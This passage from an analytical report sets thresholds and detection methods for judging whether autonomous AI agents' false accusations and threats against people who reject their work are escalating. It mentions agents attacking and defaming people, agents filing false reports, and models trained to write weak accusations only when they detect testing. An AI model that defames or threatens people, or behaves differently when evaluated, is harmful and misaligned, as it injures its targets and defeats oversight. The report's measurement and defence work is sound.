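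"Social order" also needs a definition. In his second post, Shambaugh names hiring, journalism, law and public discourse as the institutions under threat. He told Weiss that the existing rules on libel and extortion suit a world in which one bad actor has a single-digit number of targets. This report therefore proposes two minimum conditions for saying that he was right:

- One operator's agents have attacked at least ten people.
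- Agents' false accusations have done confirmed damage in at least two of the four institutions, for example by costing someone a job and appearing in a newspaper as fact.

A threat to the social order would easily meet these conditions, so if they aren't met, the prediction of such a threat would clearly be wrong. Neither condition is known to have been met by November 2026. The invented quotations in Ars Technica don't count, because they weren't accusations.

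If "another generation" meant one, and the release of the models was enough, the forecast has failed as far as public cases show. But Shambaugh was worried mainly about agents that no company controls. Allowing seven months for open-weight models to catch up moves the first deadline to late April 2027. If the next generation also takes about a year, the second deadline would be around mid-2028. That is close to the end of the "next couple of years" that he predicted in March 2026 would be a rough ride. If neither condition has been met by then, he was wrong about the timing.

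His other predictions need separate scores. He expected agents to become "significantly more capable" over the coming year, and they already have, with three months left. His claim that the attack would already have worked "against the right person" can't be falsified, because failing to find such a person doesn't prove there isn't one. A single confirmed victim of a similarly crude attack would make it much more plausible.

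In his third post, Shambaugh wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready". He gave no date, and the slow start doesn't refute him. Even if the number of new attacks doubled every six months, starting with one in the first six months, the total would take five years to pass 1,000.

He also gave no probability in February, and by March he was unsure of the outcome. If we treat that uncertainty as a 50% forecast, its Brier score is 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The Brier score, the usual measure of a forecast, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

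### Could people explain the results away?

Someone who believes in escalation can always say that the real attacks are hidden, and they might be right. Private accusations leave no public trace, and Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to imitate genuine grassroots activity well enough to evade detectors. But if hidden attacks are growing, searches should be finding a smaller share of all attacks than before.

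Researchers could test whether attacks are growing undetected by planting accusations against invented people on public websites, without telling the team that searches for attacks. Suppose the team finds 20 of 50 planted posts, or 40%. If it also finds 10 real attacks, there were probably about 25. The following year it again finds 10 real attacks. If the true number had quadrupled to 100, the team would be finding only 10% of them, and it would find about five of the next 50 planted posts. If it finds about 20 again, the hidden growth probably didn't happen, at least in public.

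Private attacks need a different check, such as an anonymous yearly survey of people who reject agents' work. With 1,000 people each year, it could easily detect a rise from 1% to 4% in the share who had received a threat or learned of a private accusation against them. It would miss attacks on people who never found out why they lost a job. Some escalation could therefore stay hidden, but anyone who relies on that possibility should say in advance which result would change their mind.

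People who expect the attacks to be self-limiting can explain away contrary evidence just as easily, by attributing every case, including MJ Rathbun's, to a human. Counting probable cases separately guards against this. If probable cases grew tenfold while confirmed cases stayed at zero, the sensible conclusion would be that the standard of proof was too strict.

### What if the warnings work?

A warning can turn out false because people acted on it. If Shambaugh's story led GitHub to require approval for every public post by an agent, and attacks then stopped, his forecast would still have failed, even though his warning helped stop them. The trajectory would count as self-limiting, because this report's definition includes harm that levels off when people defend themselves.

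The reason for a decline matters because attacks could return if people dropped a defence that had been working. Software projects will adopt different rules at different times, which allows a comparison. Suppose all projects start with two attacks per 1,000 rejected contributions, and a year later the rate is 0.5 in projects that began requiring approval and 1.8 in those that didn't. The rule would then probably explain most of the fall in the first group. If the rate had dropped to 0.5 in both groups, better models or more sceptical readers would be a likelier explanation.

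The comparison could mislead if projects adopt a rule just after an unusually bad month, when attacks would have fallen anyway, or if the rule pushes agents towards projects without one. Researchers can reduce the first problem by using several months of data from before the change, and detect the second by checking whether attacks rose at projects without a rule. They also need the date each project changed its rules, which is much easier to record at the time than to reconstruct later.

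### Would people game the thresholds?

Some people will try to influence any number used to judge whether the problem is getting worse. Developers could train their models to write unconvincing accusations only when the models recognise that they are being tested. Platforms have an incentive to undercount fake accounts because, as Schroeder and colleagues point out, these accounts can inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue. They recommend publishing audited figures for bot traffic, and warn that agents could corrupt a warning system based on users' reports by filing false reports against legitimate opponents.

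Publishing the thresholds while keeping the test material secret would make cheating harder. Researchers could write new fictional accusations for each round and access the models through ordinary customer accounts. They could also keep testing the models that operators use, in case developers change how they number new ones. Requiring logs for severe cases would stop someone from using staged attacks to cross the three-case threshold.

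Insurers might eventually provide a record that is harder to manipulate, because they lose money if they misjudge how common these attacks are. But Shambaugh told Weiss that the risk is difficult to quantify or hedge without laws establishing who is responsible, so claims data probably won't arrive before the first of these deadlines.

A fixed threshold can also mislead even when nobody cheats. A rise of nine points in the checking test would mean almost the same as a rise of ten, although only the second crosses the threshold. The team should publish every figure with its margin of error and its distance from the threshold, and should not move the threshold after seeing the result.
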